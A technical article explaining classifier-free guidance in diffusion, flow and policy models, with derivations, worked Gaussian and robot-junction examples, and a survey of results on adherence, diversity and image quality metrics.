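# Guidance weights as a control on how closely generative models and learned policies follow instructions

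## How one network acts as both a conditioned and an unconditioned model

Classifier-free guidance makes a generative model's output follow an instruction more closely. The network makes each prediction twice, once with the instruction and once without it, and the sampling procedure exaggerates the difference between the two predictions by a chosen number, the guidance weight. Ho and Salimans (2022) developed the technique for image generation in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, and others have since applied it to game-playing agents, robot arms, simulated humanoids and language models. The weight is used only when the model is run, so anyone running the model can raise or lower it without retraining.

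A generative model draws samples from a probability distribution learned from examples. In *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, Holderrieth and Erives (2025) use pictures of dogs as an example. Many images fit the word "dog" to varying degrees and none is the single best, so generating one means sampling from a distribution of images. A conditional generative model also takes an input, called the condition, that describes what the output should be. The condition may be a class label or a sentence, and one network has to handle any value of it.

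A policy, which models behaviour, likewise gives a probability distribution over an agent's actions, given what the agent observes. It can also take a condition, such as an instruction in words, a goal to reach, or a desired return (the total reward the agent should collect).

Supplying a condition does not guarantee that it has much effect. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) built an agent for the video game Minecraft by adapting a model that others had trained on 70,000 hours of gameplay. Even when given a goal, the agent often continued the behavior it had learned from that gameplay. Part of the reason is probably the training objective, which measures only how well the network predicts the examples. When the observation alone is usually enough to predict the next action, the condition can lower the prediction error only slightly, so a network that makes little use of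 it does nearly as well in training as one that makes full use of it.

### Removing noise in steps

Ho and Salimans worked with diffusion models, which gradually turn noise into data. During training, the network receives a clean example mixed with Gaussian noise and learns to predict the noise. To generate an example, the sampler starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats.

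The predicted noise is useful because it is, up to a factor, the score: the gradient of the log-probability density with respect to the sample. The score points in the direction in which the noisy sample would most quickly become more probable. With z for the noisy sample and σ for the standard deviation of the noise,

predicted noise ≈ −σ ∇ log p(z).

Flow models work in much the same way, but they predict a velocity instead of noise. In the simplest sampler that Holderrieth and Erives describe, each step adds a small multiple of the learned velocity to the current sample. Robot policies can also work this way. The policy in *ACG* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) starts from random numbers in the shape of a short sequence of future actions and turns them into a usable motion in 16 steps.

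### The separate classifier

Before Ho and Salimans, researchers strengthened a condition by adding a second network. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) trained a classifier to recognise the class of an image at any noise level. At every sampling step, they shifted the sample z along the gradient of log p(y | z), where p(y | z) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wanted class y. They named the method classifier guidance.

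The diffusion model describes the next, slightly cleaner sample by a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. To restrict the draw to class y, we multiply this Gaussian by the classifier's probability of y. If the step is small, the logarithm of that probability is nearly linear across the width of the Gaussian. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function gives another Gaussian with the same covariance, and here its mean is μ + Σg, where g is the gradient of that logarithm.

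This argument multiplies the gradient by a factor of 1. For an unconditional model of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes, that factor was too weak. The classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% of belonging to the desired class, but they did not look as if they belonged to it. When Dhariwal and Nichol scaled the gradient up, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images began to look right. Multiplying the gradient by a factor s is equivalent to replacing p(y | z) with its s-th power, renormalised. When s > 1, this favours images to which the classifier assigns a very high probability over those to which it assigns a moderate one. Dhariwal and Nichol also found that scaling up the gradient reduced the variety of the images, as one would expect.

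This method depends heavily on the classifier. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) isolates this dependence using one-dimensional data that form two narrow clusters, at −1 and +1. Guidance drove the samples away from the classifier's decision boundary near zero, and a different classifier could produce entirely different paths. Photographs are far more complex than these data, but the extra push still comes only from the classifier.

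Ho and Salimans objected to using a classifier for guidance. The classifier has to handle noisy images, so an off-the-shelf one generally will not work, and training another network complicates the procedure. Their more serious objection was that moving an image along a classifier's gradient is also how one makes an adversarial example, an input altered to fool a classifier. Since the standard quality metrics for generated images also rely on an image classifier, better scores might reflect images that are better at fooling classifiers. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) added that captions pose a further difficulty because free text is hard for a classifier to predict.

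### Training with the condition sometimes missing

Ho and Salimans got rid of the classifier by having one network learn two models at once. Their training loop runs as follows.

1. Draw an example x, together with its condition c, from the dataset.
2. With a fixed probability, discard c and put a placeholder, the null condition ∅, in its place.
3. Draw a noise level at random.
4. Draw Gaussian noise ε of the same shape as x.
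5. Mix the two into a noisy sample z = αx + σε, where the noise level fixes α and σ.
6. Feed z and the condition, real or null, to the network, and adjust its parameters so as to shrink the squared difference between its output and ε.

The loop repeats until the error stops falling. Only step 2, known as condition dropout, differs from the ordinary training of a conditional diffusion model, and it takes one line of code. For class labels, the null condition can be one extra label. Nichol and colleagues, whose model takes captions, used an empty caption.

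The squared error in step 6 explains why this produces an unconditional model. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the noise that could have led to z. With a dog breed's label as input, the network learns the average over pictures of that breed, which is the conditional noise prediction. Training pairs the placeholder with a random selection from the whole dataset, so with the placeholder as input the network learns the average over all pictures, which is the unconditional noise prediction. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) accordingly treats the null label as one more value of the condition, which merges the two training objectives into one.

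The probability of dropping the condition during training is chosen by experiment. Ho and Salimans tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on small ImageNet images. The two lower values did about equally well and 0.5 did consistently worse, so they concluded that the unconditional task needs only a small part of the network's capacity. Later models mostly use similar or lower probabilities. Lifshitz and colleagues drop the goal with probability 0.1, while *GATS* (Żołna, Cabi and colleagues, 2024) masks the text instruction of its robot agents with a probability of only 0.02. At that rate one training example in fifty is unconditional, which is little training for a prediction that guidance relies on as much as the conditional one. Dropout can also be added to an existing conditional model. Nichol and colleagues first trained their model in the usual way, then fine-tuned it with 20% of the captions emptied.

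### Sampling with two passes

The sampler begins with pure noise. At each step the network runs twice on the same noisy sample, once with c and once with ∅, and the sampler combines the two noise predictions:

guided prediction = ε(z, ∅) + s × [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)].

The sampler uses the guided prediction to estimate the clean example, then draws the next, less noisy sample from a Gaussian centred on a weighted combination of the current sample z and that estimate. It repeats this until the last step, when it returns the estimate. After the first step, both the conditional and unconditional passes start from a sample that guidance has already changed, so the unconditional prediction also depends on the earlier guided steps.

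At s = 0, the bracketed term is multiplied by zero, so the result is the unconditional model. At s = 1, the two unconditional terms cancel and the conditional model remains. Above 1, the guided prediction lies on the line from the unconditional prediction through the conditional one, past the conditional one.

The second pass doubles the computation at each step. Ho and Salimans acknowledge that a classifier is usually smaller and faster than a generative model. When they halved their number of steps for a fair comparison with Dhariwal and Nichol, their image model scored worse on one of the standard quality metrics. Lifshitz and colleagues run both versions of the input through the network as one batch, which can save time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

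### Where the formula comes from

Bayes' rule gives the probability of the condition given the noisy sample:

p(c | z) = p(z | c) p(c) / p(z).

The ratio p(z | c) / p(z) acts as an implicit classifier. It is large where a sample is much more probable under the condition than without it, and so measures how strongly the sample points to the condition. Now take logarithms, and then gradients with respect to z. The term p(c) does not depend on z and drops out:

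∇ log p(c | z) = ∇ log p(z | c) − ∇ log p(z).

The gradient for which Dhariwal and Nichol had trained a classifier is therefore a difference of two scores, and a network trained with condition dropout estimates both. Classifier guidance of strength s on an unconditional model becomes

∇ log p(z) + s ∇ log p(c | z) = ∇ log p(z) + s [∇ log p(z | c) − ∇ log p(z)].

Multiplying both sides by −σ turns the scores into noise predictions and the right-hand side into the sampler's formula. Before that multiplication, the left-hand side is the score of the product p(z) p(c | z)^s. Renormalised, this product is the tilted distribution, which is the ideal target of guidance, although the finished samples do not in general follow it.

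The guided prediction also equals s × ε(z, c) − (s − 1) × ε(z, ∅), so the unconditional prediction has a negative weight when s exceeds 1. Ho and Salimans explain intuitively that guidance raises the likelihood of the sample under the condition and lowers its likelihood without the condition. It therefore favors outputs characteristic of the given instruction over outputs that would be common under any instruction.

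All of this holds for exact scores, but a trained network only estimates them. A vector field is the gradient of some function only if it integrates to zero around every closed loop, and nothing in an ordinary neural network enforces this. As Ho and Salimans note, the difference between two network outputs therefore need not be the gradient of any classifier. They count this in favour of their method, because if the steps do not follow a classifier's gradient, a gradient attack on a classifier cannot explain the good results on classifier-based metrics.

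That answers the charge of fooling the metrics, but it also removes the theoretical support. Without a classifier behind the formula, no theorem guarantees that amplifying the difference will give sensible results. Even a classifier obtained by exactly inverting the generative model might be a poor guide, since Ho and Salimans cite earlier work in which classifiers derived from generative models generally did worse than classifiers trained directly. Experiments have found that weights well above 1 help, but this needs checking for each new kind of model.

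If the conditional and unconditional predictions are the same, their difference is zero and the guidance weight has no effect. Guidance can therefore amplify the network's learned response to the condition, but it cannot create one.

### Two conventions for the weight

Nichol and colleagues write the weight as s in the form above. *CFG-Zero* (2025), a paper on flow models, uses the same form with the symbol ω. Ho and Salimans instead write (1 + w) × conditional − w × unconditional, so w is only the extra weight beyond the plain conditional model. Lifshitz and colleagues, Żołna and colleagues, and Park and colleagues use this second form with the symbol λ. Multiplying out gives w = λ = s − 1.

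| s | w or λ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | unconditional model: the condition has no effect |
| 1 | 0 | plain conditional model |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | effect of the condition amplified one and a half times |
| 2 | 1 | effect doubled |
| 4 | 3 | effect quadrupled |

The scale in classifier guidance can follow either convention. It equals s when the classifier guides an unconditional model, and s − 1 when it guides a model that already takes the class as an input, because such a model contributes one unit of the condition's effect. A "guidance scale of 1" in a paper may therefore mean either no amplification, in the first case, or a doubling of the condition's effect, in the second.

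In flow models, guidance combines the two predicted velocities. With Gaussian noise, the velocity at a point is a multiple of the score plus a multiple of the point. The weights on the two predictions, s and 1 − s, add to 1, so the part that depends only on the point stays the same and guidance changes only the score.

### The same combination for a policy that picks from a list

Many policies choose among a finite set of actions. The network outputs one number per action, a logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Żołna and colleagues apply guidance directly to the logits. With l for the logits, x for the observation and the weight converted to s, their guided policy is

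softmax( l(x, ∅) + s × [l(x, c) − l(x, ∅)] ).

Both passes include the observation. Park and colleagues state this explicitly for their robot policies, where guidance removes only the text. The unconditional policy then models what people in the training data tended to do in such a scene, whatever their instructions were.

A logit is a log-probability plus a constant that the softmax cancels. The guided probability of an action a is therefore proportional to

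p(a | x) × [p(a | x, c) / p(a | x)]^s.

This case involves no gradients, and the doubt about whether a classifier exists no longer applies. For any single choice of action, though not for a long sequence of choices, the guided policy is exactly the tilted distribution built from the network's two outputs, which may themselves be inaccurate.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction where it can go straight on, turn left or brake. Without an instruction, its policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With the instruction "turn left", the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The instruction triples the chance of a left turn, but the robot still goes straight on more than half the time.

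The ratio of conditional to unconditional probability is 0.75 for going straight on, 3 for turning left and 1 for braking. At s = 2, each unconditional probability is multiplied by the square of its ratio, which gives 0.8 × 0.75² = 0.45 for going straight on, 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 for turning left and 0.1 × 1² = 0.1 for braking. Dividing these by their total, 1.45, gives the guided policy. The last column of the table shows the entropy, the average of −log p over the policy's choices, which is 0 nats when one action is certain and about 1.10 nats when all three are equally likely.

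| s | Straight on | Turn left | Brake | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

At s = 1.5, turning left and going straight are equally probable. A robot that always took its most probable action would follow the instruction at every weight above 1.5 and at none below it.

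The entropy rises before it falls because the unconditional policy strongly favours one action. As guidance moves probability from that action to a rare one, there are intermediate weights at which both are fairly likely. By s = 4, guidance has removed most of the variety, in line with its reputation. Exchanging the two policies, so that the instruction favours what the robot mostly does anyway, makes the entropy fall from the start, with values of about 0.90, 0.64, 0.41 and 0.21 nats at s = 0, 1, 2 and 4. Whether a given weight reduces variety depends on how the unconditional distribution compares with the instruction.

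### Adherence, diversity and competence

Judging the guidance weight as a control requires distinguishing its several effects. Adherence is how closely the output follows the condition, regardless of the output's quality. For the robot at the junction, adherence is the probability of a left turn, which rises from 0.10 to 0.96. Diversity is how much outputs vary for the same condition, and the entropy column measures it.

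Competence is whether the behaviour works at all, for example whether the robot stays upright, the grasp holds, or the text is fluent. The braking column suggests how guidance can damage competence. Braking is as probable with the instruction as without it, so the instruction gives no reason to brake less. Guidance still cuts the probability of braking from 0.10 to 0.01, because the left turn takes up nearly all of the total probability. If a robot at this junction needs to brake one time in ten, the guided robot will follow the instruction but have accidents because it brakes too rarely.

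Experimenters often report a single success rate, which doesn't separate how well an agent follows instructions from how skillfully it carries them out. Żołna and colleagues tested their agents on Language-Table, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm pushes blocks according to an instruction. Their image-based agent succeeded in 89.0% of 500 episodes with guidance at s = 1.5, compared with 83.2% without guidance. The arm can fail by pushing the wrong block or by pushing the right one badly, and the 5.8-point gain may come from fewer failures of either kind. Two video-based agents gained 3.2 and 0.6 points, which could be due to chance with 500 episodes per figure.

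Results from Park and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity matters in practice. They worked with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that takes camera images and a text instruction and outputs actions. Across two simulated benchmarks and two tasks on a real arm, classifier-free guidance raised average success from 38.8% to 42.5%. Their own method keeps the instruction in both passes and steers the policy away from a damaged copy of itself. In that copy, the actions within a planned sequence can no longer influence one another, which makes the motion less smooth. This method raised average success to 53.6%. The gain can hardly come from amplifying the instruction, since both passes contained it. The robot moved more smoothly, which matters a great deal in fine manipulation tasks. A reader who saw only the success rates could have attributed either gain to better instruction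 following.

Success rates don't measure diversity, since an agent with one way of doing a task scores the same as an agent with ten. They can also hide large effects that cancel out. Suppose a higher weight increases the number of trials in which an arm goes to the correct object from 60 to 90 out of 100, but reduces the share of grasps that hold from 80% to 50%. Successes then fall from 48 to 45, and an experimenter who measured only success would conclude that the weight made almost no difference.

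## The weight in a Gaussian model that can be solved exactly

A success rate mixes together different effects of the guidance weight, but we can compute them separately in a simple enough mathematical model. We start with the tilted distribution because a few lines of calculus show how it changes as the weight rises.

### One quantity that never falls

Write r(x) = p(x | c) / p(x) for the implicit classifier. The tilted distribution with weight s is

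p_s(x) = p(x) r(x)^s / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the integral of p(x) r(x)^s over all outputs. Let A(s) be the average of log r(x) when x follows p_s. The derivative of log Z(s) with respect to s is exactly this average, so

d/ds log p_s(x) = log r(x) − A(s).

Differentiating A(s) then gives

dA/ds = ∫ log r(x) [log r(x) − A(s)] p_s(x) dx = variance of log r(x) under p_s.

A variance cannot be negative, so A(s) never falls as s rises. It stays constant only if r is the same for every output that can occur, and then the condition carries no information. The proof requires Z(s) to be finite. The proof also covers a policy that picks from a list if a sum replaces the integral.

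The guarantee applies to an average, so it does not ensure that a particular desired output becomes more likely. By the formula for log p_s(x), raising the weight makes an output more likely while its log r is above the average, and less likely once the average exceeds its log r. Suppose a robot is told to turn left and can go straight on, turn left smoothly or swerve left. The probabilities of these actions are 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02 without the instruction and 0.56, 0.36 and 0.08 with it, so the ratios are 0.7, 2 and 4.

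| s | Straight on | Smooth left | Swerve left | A(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.36 |

The smooth turn, which is presumably what the operator wants, becomes more likely until the guidance weight s reaches about 2.4, and then nearly disappears. Swerves replace it because robots hardly ever swerve left without being told to turn, so a swerve is stronger evidence of the instruction than a smooth turn is. The proof does not depend on whether the robot stays upright, so it does not establish anything about competence.

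### Overshoot in one dimension

In a model with continuous outputs, the condition c is drawn from N(0, 1) and the output x is c plus independent noise from N(0, 1), where the second number is the variance. Without the condition, x follows N(0, 2), and given c = 1, it follows N(1, 1).

The logarithm of the tilted density is, up to a constant,

−s (x − 1)² / 2 − (1 − s) x² / 4.

The coefficient of −x²/2 is s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2, and the coefficient of x is s. The tilted distribution is therefore a Gaussian with

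mean 2s / (1 + s) and variance 2 / (1 + s).

At s = 1 this is the true conditional distribution. At s = 3 the mean is 1.5 and the variance 0.5, so the samples overshoot the true mean and cluster more tightly. As s tends to infinity, they converge on x = 2, where r(x) is largest. That value is the strongest evidence that c was 1, but the most typical value when c is 1 is x = 1. The density at x = 1 rises from 0.40 at s = 1 to a peak of 0.45 at s = √5, then falls to 0.15 by s = 10.

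### What the sampler produces instead

A diffusion sampler combines the two scores at every noise level, and the result can be quite different from the tilted distribution.

Suppose the noising process adds Gaussian noise of variance u without shrinking the data, a choice known as variance-exploding noise. At level u the conditional density is N(1, 1 + u) and the unconditional one N(0, 2 + u). A deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise between steps, starts at a very large u and follows dx/du = −½ × score down to u = 0. With the guided score at s = 3 this becomes

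dx/du = 3(x − 1) / [2(1 + u)] − x / (2 + u).

Its solution, which substitution confirms, is

x(u) = [K (1 + u)^(3/2) + 3u + 4] / (2 + u),

where the starting point fixes the constant K. At large u the right-hand side is close to K√u + 3. The sampler starts from noise of variance u, beside which the 3 is negligible, so K follows N(0, 1). At u = 0 the solution is x = 2 + K/2. The finished samples have mean 2 and variance 0.25, whereas the tilted distribution has 1.5 and 0.5.

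For general s, the same steps give a variance of 2^(1−s) and a mean of s × 2^((1−s)/2) × ∫₀¹ (1 + q²)^((s−1)/2) dq. The last two columns of the table show the average of log r(x), which cannot exceed 0.847 in this model.

| s | Tilted mean, variance | Guided mean, variance | Average log r, tilted | Average log r, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| 2 | 1.33, 0.67 | 1.62, 0.50 | 0.569 | 0.686 |
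| 3 | 1.50, 0.50 | 2.00, 0.25 | 0.659 | 0.784 |
| 4 | 1.60, 0.40 | 2.22, 0.13 | 0.707 | 0.804 |
| 6 | 1.71, 0.29 | 2.39, 0.03 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| 10 | 1.82, 0.18 | 2.35, 0.00 | 0.793 | 0.816 |

Above s = 3, the guided mean moves past x = 2, the point most characteristic of the condition. The average of log r falls very slightly between s = 4 and s = 6. This happens even with perfect scores and infinitely small steps, so the guarantee for the tilted distribution does not hold for deterministic guided sampling.

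Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, solved the same model for c = 0 under a different noising process and found the same variance, 2^(1−s). For the stochastic sampler, which adds fresh noise at each step, they found a variance of (2 − 2^(2−2s)) / (2s − 1), which is 0.39 at s = 3. Repeating the derivation for c = 1 gives a mean of 2 − 2^(1−s), which is 1.75 at s = 3. The same model at the same weight thus gives three different results, depending on whether we compute the tilt, sample with fresh noise or sample without it, so a weight tuned for one sampler may not suit another.

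### Why the two distributions differ

The sampler's targets at successive noise levels are not noised versions of a single distribution, but it removes noise as if they were. With s = 3 and u = 1, tilting the clean data and then adding noise gives mean 1.5 and variance 1.5. Adding noise first and then tilting, as guidance does, gives mean 1.8 and variance 1.2. The discrepancy grows with the noise, and at very high noise levels the noise-then-tilt mean approaches 3, which is s times the conditional mean. The early steps therefore move the samples too far out, and the later steps do not fully correct this.

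*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) explains why guidance differs in general from tilting the clean data. A noisy sample z could have come from many clean outputs x. Tilting the clean data averages p(c | x)^s over these outputs, while guidance averages p(c | x) first and then raises the average to the power s. The two agree at s = 0 and s = 1, or if all the clean outputs that could have produced z have the same p(c | x).

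An exact formula for the gap comes from Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*. Deterministic guided sampling produces the tilted distribution multiplied by

exp( −½ s(s − 1) × D ),

and renormalised, where D adds up the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional scores along the path that leads to the output. For s above 1, this penalises outputs whose paths crossed regions where the two scores disagree. In the Gaussian model they agree at x = 2 + u, which is above most paths, so the penalty favours larger values. Working out the integral at s = 3 doubles the precision (one over the variance) from 2 to 4 and moves the mean from 1.5 to 2, which reproduces the direct solution.

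Bradley and Nakkiran's theorem concerns the stochastic sampler. In the limit of small steps, each guided step is equivalent to a deterministic denoising step under the plain conditional model, followed by one step of Langevin dynamics on the tilt at the current noise level, with weight 2s − 1 instead of s. Langevin dynamics moves along a distribution's score and adds noise, and would sample that distribution if repeated for long enough. Guidance takes only one such step before the noise level changes, so the samples don't converge to the tilt. Taking several Langevin steps per noise level should bring them closer to a true tilt, but requires more passes through the network.

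McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, avoid the mismatch in one restricted case, where the data are binary and the tilt is linear in the data. The correct denoiser is then the original one evaluated at a shifted and rescaled input. Ordinary training does not cover those inputs, so they train the network on randomly rescaled data.

A weaker guarantee holds for the stochastic sampler. In *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution*, Li and Jiao (2025) proved that, for general data and exact scores, guidance lowers the average of 1 / p(c | x) compared with s = 1. The samples that match the condition worst dominate this average, so a lower average mostly reflects fewer very poor matches. The theorem compares guidance only with no guidance, and does not establish that a higher weight always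 beats a lower one. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) later extended the approach to rewards other than the classifier probability in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*.

Guidance can still make individual samples worse. Li and Jiao ran a one-dimensional mixture 10,000 times at each weight and generated 20 images for each of 1,000 ImageNet classes. At every weight they tried below s = 11, some guided samples had a lower classifier probability than their unguided counterparts, even though the average improved.

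### Pushing samples away from the other classes

The gap between the tilted distribution and the sampler's output is clearest when the classes do not overlap. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) considered two classes that occupy separate intervals. Every point in the wanted interval belongs to the wanted class with certainty, so the tilted distribution is the same for every s above 0. Yet they proved that, as the weight grows, the deterministic sampler puts almost all its samples in the wanted interval near the edge farthest from the other class. With two overlapping classes, N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1), nearly all samples end up beyond √(s − 1) for large s, so the overshoot has no limit.

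*Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* reports the same kind of push for classifier-free guidance on its two-cluster data. The denoising paths bent sharply at s = 2.5, while guidance with a separate classifier barely bent them at s = 4. The researchers suspect that condition dropout causes the difference. They think guidance helps because classes mix near the boundary and networks learn such regions badly. However, guidance also makes legitimate outputs near the boundary rare. To address this, they train a second flow model that moves each generated sample towards its nearest real example.

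Their criticism of the underlying theory is less convincing. They compared a conditional model with an unconditional model combined with a classifier, found that the two produced different samples, and blamed the assumption that noising works the same way for every class. But that assumption holds by construction, because noise is added without regard to the class. Imperfect networks and a finite number of steps are more likely causes.

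### When high dimension helps

Images have many thousands of dimensions, and the overshoot may be mostly a low-dimensional problem. Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, analysed two equally likely Gaussian classes in d dimensions, centred at +m and −m, with the length of m growing as √d. For the class at +m, the difference between the two scores is proportional to

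m × [1 − tanh(k x·m)],

where k is positive and depends on the noise level. Guidance therefore acts only along the line between the classes and leaves every other direction alone.

Early in sampling, the noisy sample could still belong to either class, and guidance pushes it towards the right one. The sample's class is settled at what the paper calls the speciation time. After that, the tanh is very close to 1, so the conditional and unconditional scores coincide and guidance has no effect. The sample's details form in this later phase, effectively under the conditional model without guidance. As d goes to infinity, the output follows the true conditional distribution at any guidance weight.

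For large but finite d, the early push leaves a relative overshoot of order 1/√d and somewhat reduces the variance. Simulations with 10,000 paths are consistent with this. Guidance shifted the mean and narrowed the distribution in two dimensions, but both effects nearly vanished in 200 dimensions, even at s = 16.

High dimension alone is not enough, however. In d independent copies of the Gaussian model above, each with its own condition, the scores separate by coordinate, so at s = 3 every coordinate has mean 2 and variance 0.25 for any d. The two-class model avoids this problem because the noisy sample's class is determined early. A condition that specifies a degree, such as how far to turn, may never be determined in this way before the noise is gone.

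Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues also measured the score difference in trained image models, where it rose and then decayed during sampling, as in their mixtures. They rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison supports the shape of the curve but cannot show that guidance becomes negligible late in sampling.

Their analysis suggests a family of generalised forms of guidance. Standard guidance adds (s − 1) times the score difference to the conditional score. They let this multiplier depend on the noise level and on δ, the size of the difference. The high-dimensional result still holds as long as the multiplier times δ goes to zero with δ. Their main proposal, power-law guidance, sets the multiplier to ω δ^(−α) with α below 1, so the added term has size ω δ^(1−α). The family also includes guidance that acts only in a chosen interval of noise levels and weights that follow a fixed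 schedule.

On an ImageNet model, power-law guidance improved the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images as a group are from real ones, from 2.24 to 2.09. Recall, which estimates how much of the variety in real images the model covers, rose from 0.575 to 0.596. On one text-to-image model, recall rose only from 0.562 to 0.565. The method has an extra parameter to tune, which may account for part of these gains.

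### A coarse unconditional model

The claim that guidance switches itself off depends on the unconditional network reproducing a class in as much detail as the conditional one, once the sample has committed to that class. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, doubt that real networks do this, because unconditional images look far worse than conditional ones. They model the conditional distribution as a mixture of several clusters and the unconditional one as a single Gaussian that only roughly covers them.

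Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, had made a similar assumption and found that guidance matters in the late phase too. Early on, guidance draws samples towards s times the average of the clusters, which favours the dominant cluster. In the middle phase, each sample falls into one cluster. The region from which samples reach a weaker cluster does not depend on the weight, but the early pull leaves few samples in that region. Late in sampling, guidance squeezes the samples within each cluster together and removes fine variation. The paper disagrees with Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues about this last phase because the two analyses differ on whether the unconditional model represents the clusters.

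Pfrommer and colleagues solved their version exactly for clusters that share the unconditional model's covariance and lie equally far from its mean. Guidance multiplies each cluster's offset from the unconditional mean by s. It also concentrates samples around the output produced from a starting noise of exactly zero, but only up to a limit. With just one cluster, the concentration exactly cancels the stretching, so the samples move outward and keep their original spread. The narrowing in the one-dimensional model above therefore depends on the conditional distribution being narrower than the unconditional one.

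They tested the predicted collapse on a text-to-image model, using prompts whose images split almost evenly between two types at s = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. For each weight, they generated images from the same 512 starting noises. The share of images matching the type predicted by the image from near-zero noise grew with the weight, but the other type did not disappear. Starting from exactly zero noise often gave distorted images, so they removed only the coarse structure of the noise, which makes the test approximate.

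### Where trained networks depart from the theory

Most of these results assume exact scores, and guidance magnifies any error in them. If the conditional and unconditional estimates have independent errors of equal size, the error in the guided score is √(s² + (s − 1)²) times the error in either estimate, or 3.6 times at s = 3 and 10.6 times at s = 8. The errors may partly cancel because both estimates come from one network, but this isn't guaranteed.

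Errors also matter most where the network had the least training data. In the separate-intervals model, Chidambaram and colleagues found that a strongly guided path first swings beyond the edge of the data and then returns. A small error there can stop it from returning. They proved that for any non-zero level of average error, there are cases in which a large enough weight sends nearly all samples outside the data. Their rule of thumb for such data is therefore to use the largest weight at which the path does not swing out and come back.

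The theory also assumes that the conditional and unconditional models are consistent with each other. For a class label, p(c | x) cannot exceed 1, so r(x) cannot exceed 1 / p(c) and the tilted distribution exists at every positive weight. Two imperfect predictions may violate that bound. If the network in the Gaussian model had learned an unconditional variance of 0.8 instead of 2, the precision of the tilted distribution would be 1.25 − 0.25s. This reaches zero at s = 5, so no tilted distribution would exist for s ≥ 5.

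A policy that picks from a list avoids some of these problems, because each single choice follows an exact tilt. The average of log r then rises with the weight even if the network is inaccurate. But r is the network's estimate of what the instruction implies. If the robots in the training data happened to drive more slowly whenever they were told to turn left, r is high for slow left turns, and a higher weight will make the robot slower as well as more likely to turn.

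## Image generation: prompt match against variety

Several of these effects act at once in a trained network, and the only way to find out how they combine is to measure them. Such measurements go back furthest in image generation.

### The first sweep of the weight

Ho and Salimans published the first sweep of guidance weights in 2022. They trained models on ImageNet at two resolutions, raised the weight from s = 1 to s = 5 and generated 50,000 images at each setting. They judged the images by two metrics that rely on Inception, a network that classifies photographs.

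To compute the Fréchet inception distance (FID), one runs the generated images and the real ones through Inception. Each set produces a cloud of feature vectors, and FID treats each cloud as a Gaussian. With mean μ and covariance Σ for the real (r) and generated (g) images,

FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + trace( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2 (Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2) ).

Lower is better. FID rises when the images look unrealistic, but also when they vary too little, because Σ_g then shrinks relative to Σ_r.

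The Inception Score uses the class probabilities p(y | x) that the classifier gives for each image x, and the average p(y) of these probabilities over all the generated images. It is the exponential of the average, over images, of

sum over y of p(y | x) log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ].

The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images together cover many classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it cannot exceed 1,000. A model that always produced the same perfect picture of each class would reach that maximum, so the score does not reflect loss of variety within a class. It also does not depend on which class the user asked for, so it measures adherence only indirectly.

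For images of 128×128 pixels and 256 sampling steps, Ho and Salimans obtained these figures:

| s | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 4 | 19.77 | 407 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both FID and the Inception Score. The paper's table shows FID rising, and so getting worse, from s = 1.3 onwards, although the text says it decreases monotonically between its best setting and the strongest guidance. By s = 2 the whole gain in FID has gone, but the images are far easier to recognise than without guidance. Recognisability then levels off, with the Inception Score rising by 216 points from s = 1 to s = 2 but by only 14 from s = 4 to s = 5.

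The worsening FID is consistent with the shrinking variance in the Gaussian model. Large sampling steps do not explain it, since FID at s = 5 was still 21.45 with 1,024 steps instead of 256.

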